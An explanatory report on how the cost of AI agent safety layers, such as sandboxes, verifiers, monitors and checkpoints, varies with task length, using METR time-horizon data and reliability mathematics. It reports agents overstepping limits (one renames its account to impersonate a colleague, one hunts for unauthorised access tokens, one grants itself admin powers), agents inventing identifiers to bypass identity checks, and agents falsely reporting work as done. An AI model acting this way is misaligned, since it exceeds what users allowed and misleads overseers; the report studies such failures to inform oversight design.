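# Does the cost of safety scaffolding depend on task length?

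## What safety scaffolding is and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, sees the result and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, calls its tools, stores its state and schedules checks. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four parts that every harness needs: the loop, an interface to tools, a way to choose what goes into the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Safety scaffolding is the part of the harness that watches, checks, blocks, confines or undoes the agent's actions.

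These layers use computing, money and people's time, and they sometimes block an action that was fine. They also catch mistakes that would otherwise have made the task fail. The balance may differ between a task of five steps and one of five hundred, and this matters commercially because developers and users will be tempted to switch off a layer they find too burdensome.

### Where each layer acts

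TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that simulates a software firm. One of its tasks requires an agent to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository through the company chat, copy the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt by an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro, an older model. The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator and used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It guessed at the repository's address, failed, and then wrote a message beginning "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen. After that, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

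The layers could have stopped the renaming at different points. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and one that excluded the user administration page would have made the renaming impossible. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed action or a result. If one had checked each action before it ran, with a rule that this task may only read the user directory, it would have rejected the change. Human approval happens at the same point, with the harness pausing until a person approves or rejects the action.

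A monitor reads the agent's activity and flags what looks harmful or wrong. Here it could have flagged two users with the same name, a message to Alex in Mike Chen's window, or, at the latest, the tenth identical report of waiting. A checkpoint is a saved state that has passed a check, and rollback returns the run to that state. Rolling back would have restored the agent's memory and plan, but the chat server would have kept the new name. A final audit examines the finished work before anyone relies on it, checking whether the repository is there, whether the server runs, and whether anything changed that the task gave no reason to change.

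Wang and colleagues also compare families of controls by what each adds in cost and what each leaves open. The comparison concerns design and does not measure effects. For the layers above it comes to roughly this:

| Layer | Main overhead | What it can miss or spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Setup | Channels left open; differences from the real system |
| Verifier with fixed rules | Writing the rules | Hazards no rule covers; harmless actions a rule blocks |
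| Verifier or monitor built on a model | Extra model calls | Errors the model shares with the agent; attacks adapted to it |
| Human approval | Human time | Dangers that a too trusting reviewer waves through |
| Checkpoint with rollback | Storage and delay | Effects that have already reached other systems |
| Final audit | Running tests, or model calls | Requirements that no test covers |

### Is it right, and is it allowed?

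Some checks test whether the work is correct, while others test whether an action is harmful or goes beyond what the user permitted. This distinction matters for cost because a correctness check that catches an error can raise task success directly, but a harm check can do so only where the forbidden action would also have made the task fail.

A harm check can't detect some errors. In another trace that Wang and colleagues discuss, a team of agents called HyperAgent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. One agent ran a test script that only opened an interactive window, which did not test the bug. The agent still reported that the issue "has been resolved", and added that the output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and closed the task. No agent had exceeded its permissions, but a correctness check that required a record of the test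 would have kept the task open.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission checks in its coding agent and gives an example of the reverse case. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If one had worked, the task might have finished with every test passing. But the tokens could have belonged to a different task, and the user had not authorised the search.

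Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which a user asked for read-only billing access and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Both kinds of check would catch this, because the role was not what the user had asked for and it gave powers that nobody had approved. But the correctness check would catch it only if it specified the task fully enough. A test that checked only whether the role gave access to the bills would have passed.

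Overlap also depends on what a check can read. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, because hostile instructions tend to arrive in that output. This design is meant to resist manipulation, but it makes a check poorly suited to catching ordinary mistakes. For example, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

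Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an attacker, and the agent's own goals. The two kinds of check naturally overlap on honest mistakes, where the harm comes from a false belief, such as that a shared resource is a test copy. An overeager agent, by contrast, has understood the goal, and its unauthorised shortcut may well work.

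That last possibility makes "success" ambiguous. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They counted a success as safe if the agent reached the right final state without breaking a rule, and unsafe if it broke one. Many violations came from agents that invented a user's identifier to get past a mandatory identity check. A verifier that blocks this lowers the overall success rate but not the safe success rate, so whether it reduces capability depends on which rate is used.

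### How long is a task?

Task horizon can mean the number of dependent steps in a task or the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Researchers often report a third quantity, the number of turns an agent took, where a turn is one exchange with its environment.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between the starting state and completion, which makes it a property of the task rather than of the system attempting it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define it as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions by their count, however many a particular agent uses. Similarly, a simple sub-task still counts as short when an agent takes 50 actions and fails at it.

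Even a count of necessary operations can mislead, because an agent can run independent operations in a single script. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) separate a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next command. They estimated depth by telling models how many turns they had, stopping them at that limit, and recording the smallest limit under which a task passed. Of the machine-generated tasks that their main test model could solve, 94% passed within three turns. In one dataset whose creators reported an average of 16.3 turns, the median depth was one, so in the typical task a model could issue every command at once without reading any output.

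On two human-curated sets, depth also predicted difficulty. Other models passed deeper tasks less often, even with work held constant, and turn count did not improve the prediction once depth was known. An experiment that adds a verifier and compares "short" tasks with "long" ones may therefore be sorting tasks by a model's habits if it classifies them by turn count.

Human working time is another measure of task length. The evaluation organisation METR uses it for its time-horizon curve, which tracks the length of task that agents complete at a fixed reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) records human time and expected tool calls separately because a pilot study found that they diverge between domains.

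Turns are also a flawed measure of length because failure adds to them. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and the Alex Turner run reached 98 agent actions largely by waiting. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Yet on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed, 44.0 against 39.6 on average. Hard tasks cause both long runs and failures, so a correlation between run length and failure is weak evidence about the effect of length itself.

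### Taxes, capability cost and overhead

The cost of safety is usually called the "alignment tax", which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Leike divided it into three. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready.

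A runtime layer can impose all three, though not equally. Somebody has to write the rules and configure the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that each new capability means more configuring. Delay is usually smaller, because a layer can wrap a finished model without retraining it, though testing takes time: Anthropic spent several months on it before making its classifier the default. Both of these are largely paid before any particular task begins. The performance tax is the one that can vary with the length of the task. (Safety training of the model itself can also cost capability, as Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, reviews, but that is a different intervention.)

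Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model must always make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure works only if more computing does recover the lost performance. Doubling the computing will not help an agent that meets a block and never finds an acceptable way around it.

It helps to count capability cost and overhead separately. Capability cost is the drop in task success that a safety layer causes at a stated budget of computing, turns or time. Overhead is the extra tokens (the units of text that models read and write), money, time or human attention that the layer uses, whether or not task success changes.

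A safeguard can add overhead while barely affecting what an agent does, or the reverse. A fixed rule against a whole class of commands uses almost no computing but can make some tasks impossible. Permission prompts take up users' attention, but Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of them, so nearly all of that attention had no effect on the agent's actions. Overhead can also move from one party to another. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the tokens its classifier uses, which changed who paid for the tokens but not how many the classifier used.

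### The question in exact form

Let *h* be a task's horizon in dependent steps, fixed before any agent attempts it. The quantity of interest is

Δ(*h*) = success rate with the layer − success rate without it.

When Δ is negative, its absolute value is the capability cost. The horizon has to be based on the task rather than the run, because the safety layer changes the run's length. Rejected actions lengthen the run, and a rule that halts hopeless attempts shortens it.

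The simplest comparison gives the agent the same number of turns with and without the safety layer. This favors the layer, because it tests whether the layer helps while ignoring how much computing it uses. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, a rejected action went back to the agent for revision, up to three attempts within one turn. The retries therefore used no extra turns, but token use rose to between 2.0 and 2.8 times that of the agent without the layer.

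For anyone paying to run the agent, a fairer test gives the bare agent the same total budget and lets it use the surplus to think longer or try again. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for several agents sharing one token budget. If the budget is *B* tokens, scaffolding such as system prompts and repeated message histories uses *C* of them, and *K* agents talk for *T* rounds, then each call has (*B* − *C*)/(*K* × *T*) tokens left for reasoning. Sharing a budget between an agent and a model-based verifier likewise leaves fewer tokens for each to reason with.

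It is hard to ensure that two systems use the same number of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) had to match the token budgets it requested, because the token counts that providers reported were unreliable. More reasoning effort also does not always improve accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

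Δ could change in several ways as *h* grows. The loss might be constant per step. Suppose a check raises a false alarm on 0.4% of steps, stopping a step that was correct and safe, and each false alarm ends the run. The layer then multiplies the success rate by 0.996 at every step. An agent that gets 99% of steps right without the layer would drop from 90% to 87% on a ten-step task and from 37% to 25% on a hundred-step task. At five hundred steps, it would succeed less than 1% of the time with or without the layer. The loss in percentage points therefore rises and then falls almost to zero, even though the harm per step is constant, so we can learn very little from results near zero success.

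If false alarms do not end the run, the loss depends on recovery, meaning that the agent finds an acceptable way to continue after a check has stopped it. The loss per step would grow with *h* if recovery became harder as more work depended on the blocked plan. It would shrink as *h* grew if the layer acted only once per run, as a final audit does, because a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting good work would be the same for a run of five steps as for one of five hundred.

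Δ could also change sign as tasks get longer. On a short task, a competent agent makes few errors, so the harm from a check's false alarms outweighs the benefit of the errors it catches. On a long task, an early error can spoil the later steps that build on it, so a check that removes the error may save more runs than it ruins. The safety layer would then have a negative tax, and developers would have a reason besides safety to keep it on. Even if the layer improved results when both agents had the same number of turns, it might not do so at equal spending, if the agent without it did better by making a second attempt.

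## How agent failure grows with task length

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, partly because they have more chances to slip and partly because a long task is more likely to include something they cannot do at all. Checking each step can help with slips, so the possible gain from safety scaffolding on long tasks depends on how many of the extra failures come from slips. Most of the evidence comes from METR's measurements.

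### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every run as a success or a failure. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks that took people from about a second to about 30 hours.

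For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, which works out at *h* × 4^(−1/β). With β at 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

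In the 2025 results, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. By March 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explained that the model had nearly exhausted the test suite. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

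On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

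A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also excludes long lists of separate jobs. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This exclusion makes its data more relevant to work in which steps depend on earlier ones, although human time is only a stand-in for the number of those steps.

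Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

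The 80% horizon needs particular care because it can fall even when an agent has become no worse at any task. METR (2026) notes that the 50% and 80% figures are not fully independent, because two numbers determine the whole fitted curve. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account of the same data, in which each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate per minute of human time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the agent's success rate on a task that takes a human *t* minutes is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon in minutes and acts as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

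Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. A 24-hour task amounts to two 12-hour tasks in a row, so the agent succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about 3.9 hours. The 90% horizon is 1.8 hours, and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

A constant failure rate would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed, and the agent rarely recovered from a failed one. Catching errors would help most in that situation. Ord found that the constant-rate curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he judged this by comparing the curves, without a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio of the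 two, 0.25, is somewhat below the 0.322 he predicted but within the margin of error.

The two curves differ most on long tasks. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, METR's curve with β at 1 gives 33% success at 24 hours and 9% at 120 hours, while Ord's gives 25% and 0.1%. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% success at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

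### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Two analyses fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, reported a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord (2026), in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline". If so, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour, and checks late in the run have fewer failures to catch.

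*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, where the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half hard, where it has a 30% chance. The hazard rate within each task would then be constant.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
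|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% |

The agent's average failure rate falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and about 14% in each of the next two, even though no individual task becomes safer as it goes on. The average falls because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by then, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy ones.

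Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao works out its extent. The hazard within a single task falls if a parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. With a suitable mix of task difficulties, any *k* at least as large as β produces exactly the same METR curve. For instance, a curve with β at 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a rising one (*k* = 2). Adding more tasks would not resolve the ambiguity, because even a perfectly measured curve of this kind could not rule out a rising hazard.

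### What repeated runs add

Zhao's solution is to measure how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, and those tasks are all equally hard, two runs will both succeed on 25% of them. If the agent instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs will both succeed on 50%. Agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data, they differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

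If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, because the total hazard is the same. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time on easy tasks and 9% on hard ones. The average is 45%, the same as for a single run of a two-hour task. Single-run success would drop to 45% at a task length of more than two hours if the hazard fell during a task, and at less than two hours if the hazard rose.

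Zhao measures this gap in doublings of task length. A value of one means the hazard is constant, a higher value means it falls, and a lower value means it rises. The data came from two public METR releases, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above one in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, so there was no sign of a falling hazard, though this does not rule one out.

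For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals were entirely below one. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54, so making a task about 23% longer doubled the total hazard. The newer release gave a less stable result. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length came from timed human attempts.

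These results rest on several assumptions that the data cannot verify:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. Runs launched together might share a broken server, for example, and the resulting agreement would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, and the result for the five models in the older release held.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length.
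- The success curve must have the shape that METR assumes.
- The first hour of an eight-hour task must be like a one-hour task. Without this, the result describes how difficulty varies between tasks and not what happens during one.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. An eight-hour task may require harder thinking, not just more of the same work. Failure would then rise faster than human time even if the hazard stayed constant during every run. So the case for a falling hazard has lost its main support, but Zhao's analysis does not show that the hazard rises. As Zhao says, finding out requires observing the same task at several lengths.

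### Lengthening a single task

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) varied the length of a task while keeping the kind of work the same. They gave a model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to plan, so the experiment tested only whether it could keep executing the steps correctly.

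Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate over later turns, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline was not just the result of one early mistake carried forward.

They then tested whether mistakes cause further mistakes by editing the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. A long history without errors also reduced accuracy, but by less. They call the extra loss of accuracy caused by earlier errors self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

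In *A quantitative study of sustained focus in large language models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat a simple operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, rather than following the smooth exponential decline that a constant error rate would produce. This is more direct evidence of a rising hazard than METR's curves, because the operation stayed the same and only the number of repetitions changed.

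Both experiments used models from 2025 on artificial tasks that gave little chance to notice a mistake, whereas a coding agent often sees an error message or a failed test and can go back and fix it. Since reasoning reduced self-conditioning, the effect may also be weaker in current agents. Where self-conditioning does occur, a safety layer that catches a bad step early could also prevent later errors. It might have to remove the bad step from the agent's context, because a rejected mistake that stays there could still influence later steps.

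### What checks could repair

Small errors can account for much of the failure on long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and cannot recover from an error has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A scaffolding layer that repaired 90% of errors without blocking any good steps would produce the same increase without improving the underlying model.

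GPT-5's results suggest where such a layer could help. On tasks it always solved, a check could only add cost. On tasks it sometimes solved, the agent evidently could succeed, so catching its mistakes could turn some failures into successes. Tasks it always failed are harder to interpret. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent that is 99% reliable per step would probably fail a 500-step task all six times, even if it could do each step.

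Other failures occur because the model lacks an ability the task requires, and rejecting bad work does not supply it. In one task from METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A perfect verifier could have rejected every design, but that would have left none to use.

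## When a check raises or lowers success: the mathematics

A longer task gives a check more slips to catch but also more correct steps to interrupt. A simple model shows how these effects balance and under what conditions task length changes whether the check raises or lowers success.

### One step at a time

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and a check examines every step. The check catches a share *d* of the errors, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those caught. The check also raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the correct steps. A share *g* of those false alarms make the run fail because the agent finds no other way to continue.

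A step can then end well in two ways. Either the agent gets it right and no false alarm ruins it, or the agent gets it wrong and the check leads to a repair. Adding the two probabilities gives the chance of a good step:

*q* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *fg*) + *edr*

Without the check, the chance is 1 − *e*. So the check helps exactly when

*edr* > (1 − *e*)*fg*.

The number of steps does not appear in this condition. If the rates stay the same throughout the task and each step is independent of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ with the check and (1 − *e*)ⁿ without it. Whichever probability is larger for one step is larger for any number of steps. A longer task therefore magnifies the effect of a check but does not change whether it helps or hurts. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives the same formula and condition in different notation.

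In this example, an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a check catches 80% of those errors. The agent repairs half of the caught errors, and half of the false alarms make the run fail. The check leaves the success rate unchanged when its false-alarm rate is about 0.8%. The table compares a check below that rate with one above it.

| Steps | Success without a check | With 0.5% false alarms | With 2% false alarms |
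|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.03% |

At 500 steps, the better check still more than doubles the chance of success, but adds less than one percentage point. The gain is largest, at about six points, on tasks of around 108 steps, and then shrinks towards zero, like the loss in the earlier false-alarm example.

### Better agents are harder to help

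The condition depends on how good the agent already is. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, compares the share of wrong answers that an extra model call corrects with the share of right answers it spoils. If a system is right 75% of the time, the call helps only when the first share is more than 3 times the second. At 95%, the factor is 19. The same formula gives 99 for an agent that gets 99% of steps right.

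So a check that helps an agent now can lower its success rate once the agent improves. If the agent in the table got only 0.1% of steps wrong and the better check stayed the same, its success rate on 100 steps would be 90.5% without the check and 73.3% with it.

In Reitich's experiments with small, older models, a check lowered one model's accuracy and raised another's. When Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers and got 10 wrong that it had previously got right, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

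Few studies measure all the rates in the mathematical model. Dastidar measured them for Leni, an AI business analyst made by Dastidar's own company. After the agent edited a spreadsheet, a program recalculated it and a small, specially trained model compared the result with the request. Of 397 spreadsheets, 40 were wrong. The check flagged eight of the wrong ones and none of the 357 correct ones. The agent repaired six of the eight.

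This raised success by 1.5 points. The sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, but even if every such alarm had ruined a correct spreadsheet, the loss would have been only 0.9 points. But each spreadsheet counts as a single step, and Dastidar notes that the data do not test whether the benefit grows on longer chains. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet did the comparing instead, the number of repairs fell from six to two, although this was a single run.

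Other checks are much less precise. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier that judged finished retail tasks rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. Suppose a check had those rates at every step, and an agent made errors on 1% of steps and fixed half of the errors the check caught. The check would raise the agent's success rate only if fewer than 2% of the false alarms made the run fail.

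In the experiment, the agent could not repair its work after a rejection, so *r* was zero and the verifier could only reduce the number of successes. Across 229 tasks, the check reduced correct results from 92 to 76 and wrong results that the agent presented as complete from 131 to 48. Many users would accept that trade, but it reduces capability.

The success of a repair often depends on what information the check gives the agent. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to factual claims. If the model never learned the correct value, flagging the error without supplying that value barely improves accuracy.

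An agent can also spoil good work while reviewing it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers spoiled at most 2.1% of the correct ones on problems with easily verified solutions, but up to 13.25% on harder benchmarks. Reviewing still raised scores overall, because the models started with many wrong answers to fix. An agent that gets only 1% of its steps wrong would do worse with review even at the 2.1% rate, because in every hundred steps it would spoil about two correct ones and could fix at most one wrong one.

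### When length does change the sign

Length can decide whether a check helps if some part of the cost or benefit is not the same at every step.

For example, suppose the safety layer ruins 5% of runs during set-up, perhaps because the sandbox lacks a tool the task requires. With the better check from the table, the layer would lower success on tasks of up to 33 steps and raise it on longer ones. Money or tokens spent once per run also matter less on long tasks, because they are spread over more steps.

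Turn limits have the opposite effect. If an agent has 100 turns and every check uses one, it can complete at most 50 steps. The better check would still raise success on a 40-step task from 67% to 71%, but on a 51-step task it would reduce success from 60% to zero.

The rates can also change as the agent's context fills up. With its other rates unchanged, the better check raises success only at steps where the agent slips more than about 0.6% of the time. If the slip rate starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step, the check lowers success on tasks shorter than about 83 steps and raises it on longer ones. The experiments with repeated operations described earlier suggest that slip rates can rise like this. A false-alarm rate that rose with length would make the check less useful on longer tasks.

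The largest effect of length, however, comes from the price of starting again.

### Checkpoints and the price of starting again

In the one-step model, a failed run ends the task. But if a check detects the failure, the agent can try again, and the key factor is then how much work it has to repeat.

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a perfect check costs as much as *v* steps. The harness runs the check after every *k* steps. If the work passes, the harness saves a checkpoint. If it fails, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the whole stretch. A stretch of *k* steps is flawless with probability *p*ᵏ, so it takes 1/*p*ᵏ attempts on average, and each attempt costs *k* + *v*. A task of *n* steps contains *n*/*k* stretches, so

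expected cost = *n*(*k* + *v*) / (*k* × *p*ᵏ).

Checking more often adds steps but reduces the work that must be repeated after an error. When checks are short and errors are rare, the best interval between checks is about √(*v*/(−ln *p*)) steps, where *v* is the number of steps a check takes and *p* is the probability of getting a step right. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and a check takes one step, the best interval is about ten steps.

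| Steps in the task | Expected cost with one final check | Expected cost with a check every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 276 | 122 |
| 1,000 | about 23 million | 1,216 |

At ten steps, regular checks and a single final check are the same. Beyond that, the work required with only a final check grows exponentially with task length, because the entire run has to be free of errors in a single attempt. Regular checks add about 22% to the work at any length.

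Frequent checks also raise the success rate when the budget is fixed. On a 100-step task with a budget of 143 steps, an agent with only a final check has enough steps for one complete attempt and succeeds 37% of the time. With a check every ten steps, the same budget covers 13 attempts at ten-step segments, ten of which must succeed, and the agent finishes the task 97% of the time. Under these assumptions, the safety layer greatly improves performance on long tasks.

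Engineers have used a similar rule on supercomputers for decades. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) describes the formulas of Young and Daly, which put the best interval between checkpoints at about √(2*C*μ), where *C* is the time to save a checkpoint and μ is the average time between errors. With an interval of *T*, saving takes a share *C*/*T* of the time. Each error destroys half an interval of work on average, which wastes another share *T*/(2μ). The total is smallest when these two shares are equal.

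The Young-Daly rule includes a factor of 2 because a crash stops the machine immediately, on average halfway through an interval. An agent's error goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent has to repeat the whole interval. With one error per hundred steps and a check or checkpoint that takes one step, the Young-Daly rule gives an interval of 14 steps, compared with ten for the agent.

When a person does the checking, it mostly takes up their time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled this time, including the time needed to find the first mistake after a check fails, which grows with the number of steps since the previous check. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the run, scheduled using their model, cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end,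 and 81% of participants preferred them.

### Imperfect checks and a test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived the checkpoint cost formula above for language-model agents. Their exact optimum is

*k*\* = ½(√(*v*² + 4*v*/β) − *v*), where β = −ln *p*.

This holds if a check adds the same overhead however many steps it covers. If the overhead is proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is one step, because checking less often doesn't reduce the total overhead.

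They also derived a law for checks that make mistakes. The agent proposes a step, and if the check rejects it, the agent makes a fresh attempt, continuing until the check accepts one. If *a* is the rate of wrong approvals, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

*ea* / ((1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ea*).

In this scheme, a false alarm adds one more attempt but never makes the run fail. In the earlier example, with a 1% slip rate, 20% wrong approvals and 0.5% false alarms, the agent now completes a 100-step task 82% of the time, compared with 43% in the one-step model. Raising false alarms to 2% lowers success only to 81%, and the agent needs about 3% more attempts than steps. The damage from false alarms therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can recover from them. Wrong approvals limit success here because the agent does not retry a step after one.

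Requiring several checks to agree reduces wrong approvals, but it also gives a correct step more chances to be rejected. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of model calls then grows faster than task length if the harness must keep the overall failure rate below a fixed target.

Combining the two methods can take less work than using either alone. In one of the paper's calculations, an agent gets 5% of steps wrong on a task of 1,020 steps. A perfect check of a whole stretch takes as much work as two steps, while a quick check of a single step takes a fifth as much work as a step but makes some mistakes. With only perfect checks, about one every five steps, the total work is 1.81 steps for each step of the task. With only quick checks, it is 1.63, because each step needs two of them to keep the failure rate below 5%. With one quick check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps, it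 is 1.41, and the final result is always correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers, each step using the previous answer. They used one set of chains to estimate the model's error rate, which was 4.9% per step, and fixed their predictions before running the model on other chains. They predicted that 45% of chains would succeed without checks, and 51 out of 100 did.

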